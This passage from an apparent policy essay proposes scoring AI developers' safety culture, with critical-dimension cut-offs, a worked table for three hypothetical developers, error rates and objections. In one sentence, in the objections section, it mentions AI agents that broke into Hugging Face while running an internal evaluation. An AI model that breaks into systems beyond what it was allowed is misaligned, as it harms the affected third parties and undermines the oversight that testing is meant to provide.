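1. **Critical dimensions.** The cut-off is 3.5. With a standard error of 0.15 and the same allowance for error as before, a developer fails below 3.25 and clears the cut-off above 3.75. Anything between is unresolved and leads to more interviews.
2. **Other dimensions.** The average of the other four scores must be at least 3.5.

| Dimension | Developer P | Developer Q | Developer R |
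|---|---|---|---|
| Raising concerns (critical) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Authority to stop (critical) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Acting on incidents | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Leadership | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Learning | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Questioning attitude | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| **Average of all six** | **4.2** | **3.8** | **3.7** |
| Average of the last four | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| **Result** | **Fails** | **Unresolved** | **Passes** |

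P has the highest total but is the only one to fail. Full marks on its other five dimensions would raise its total to 4.65, but it would still fail. R has the lowest total and passes because its strengths elsewhere offset its 3.0 for acting on incidents. If that dimension were also critical, R would fail. Anyone who finds R's pass unacceptable has a good reason to add acting on incidents to the list of critical dimensions.

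The middle band makes the rule less lenient than one that passes every developer within the margin of error. For a single critical dimension, the results are:

| True score | Fails | Unresolved | Clears the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 5% | Almost never |
| 3.3 | 38% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 3.7 | 0.1% | 62% | 38% |
| 4.0 | Almost never | 5% | 95% |

These requirements would create a lot of follow-up work. If errors are independent, a developer with a true score of 3.7 on both critical dimensions would clear both at the first attempt only 14% of the time. The follow-up would be a serious burden for a regulator with 100 nuclear sites, but it is manageable with half a dozen AI developers.

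A survey with a minimum response rate provides a standard error for raising concerns, but authority to stop is better assessed through an exercise. Several auditors could watch how staff respond to an unannounced alert and score the response independently, and the spread of their scores would give a rough standard error. OpenAI's 2023 framework already recommended safety drills at least once a year, so the idea shouldn't be too strange to developers.

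The consequences of failing to meet the minimum requirements could depend on how the developer's models are rated. A developer that failed could keep selling its existing products, but would have to wait for an outside investigation before releasing a model rated Critical in any category. The model's safeguards would then no longer compensate for doubts about the people who had tested them.

### Objections

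Developers could reasonably object that nobody has shown that 3.5 is the right cut-off, or that these scores predict incidents. This is a good argument against attaching serious consequences to a failing score straight away, so for the first two or three assessments the body could publish the profiles and use failing scores only to decide where to send interviewers. The objection is a weaker argument against having minimum requirements at all, because there is no more evidence that a high total score predicts safety than that meeting the minimums does.

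A strict rule might also lead employees to give false answers, as it could at a nuclear site. If a bad score could delay a model worth billions of dollars, employees who own shares might lie even without pressure from their managers. Surveys of former employees would catch only some of this.

Testing a model directly does not fully replace assessing its developer's safety culture, though some people would rather rely on testing alone. Outsiders usually see a model late, and some of the danger arises during training and internal testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running an internal evaluation. If independent experts could test a model thoroughly, it would matter less whether the developer's own staff were candid.

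Competition is harder to deal with, because a developer that submitted to the rule could fall behind one that didn't, and the careless company might then build the most powerful models. A law that covered every large developer would reduce this problem within its jurisdiction, which a voluntary accord can't do. Competition is therefore a reason to begin with consequences that take little of a developer's time, such as published profiles and outside interviews, and to reserve delays for models whose risks justify them.
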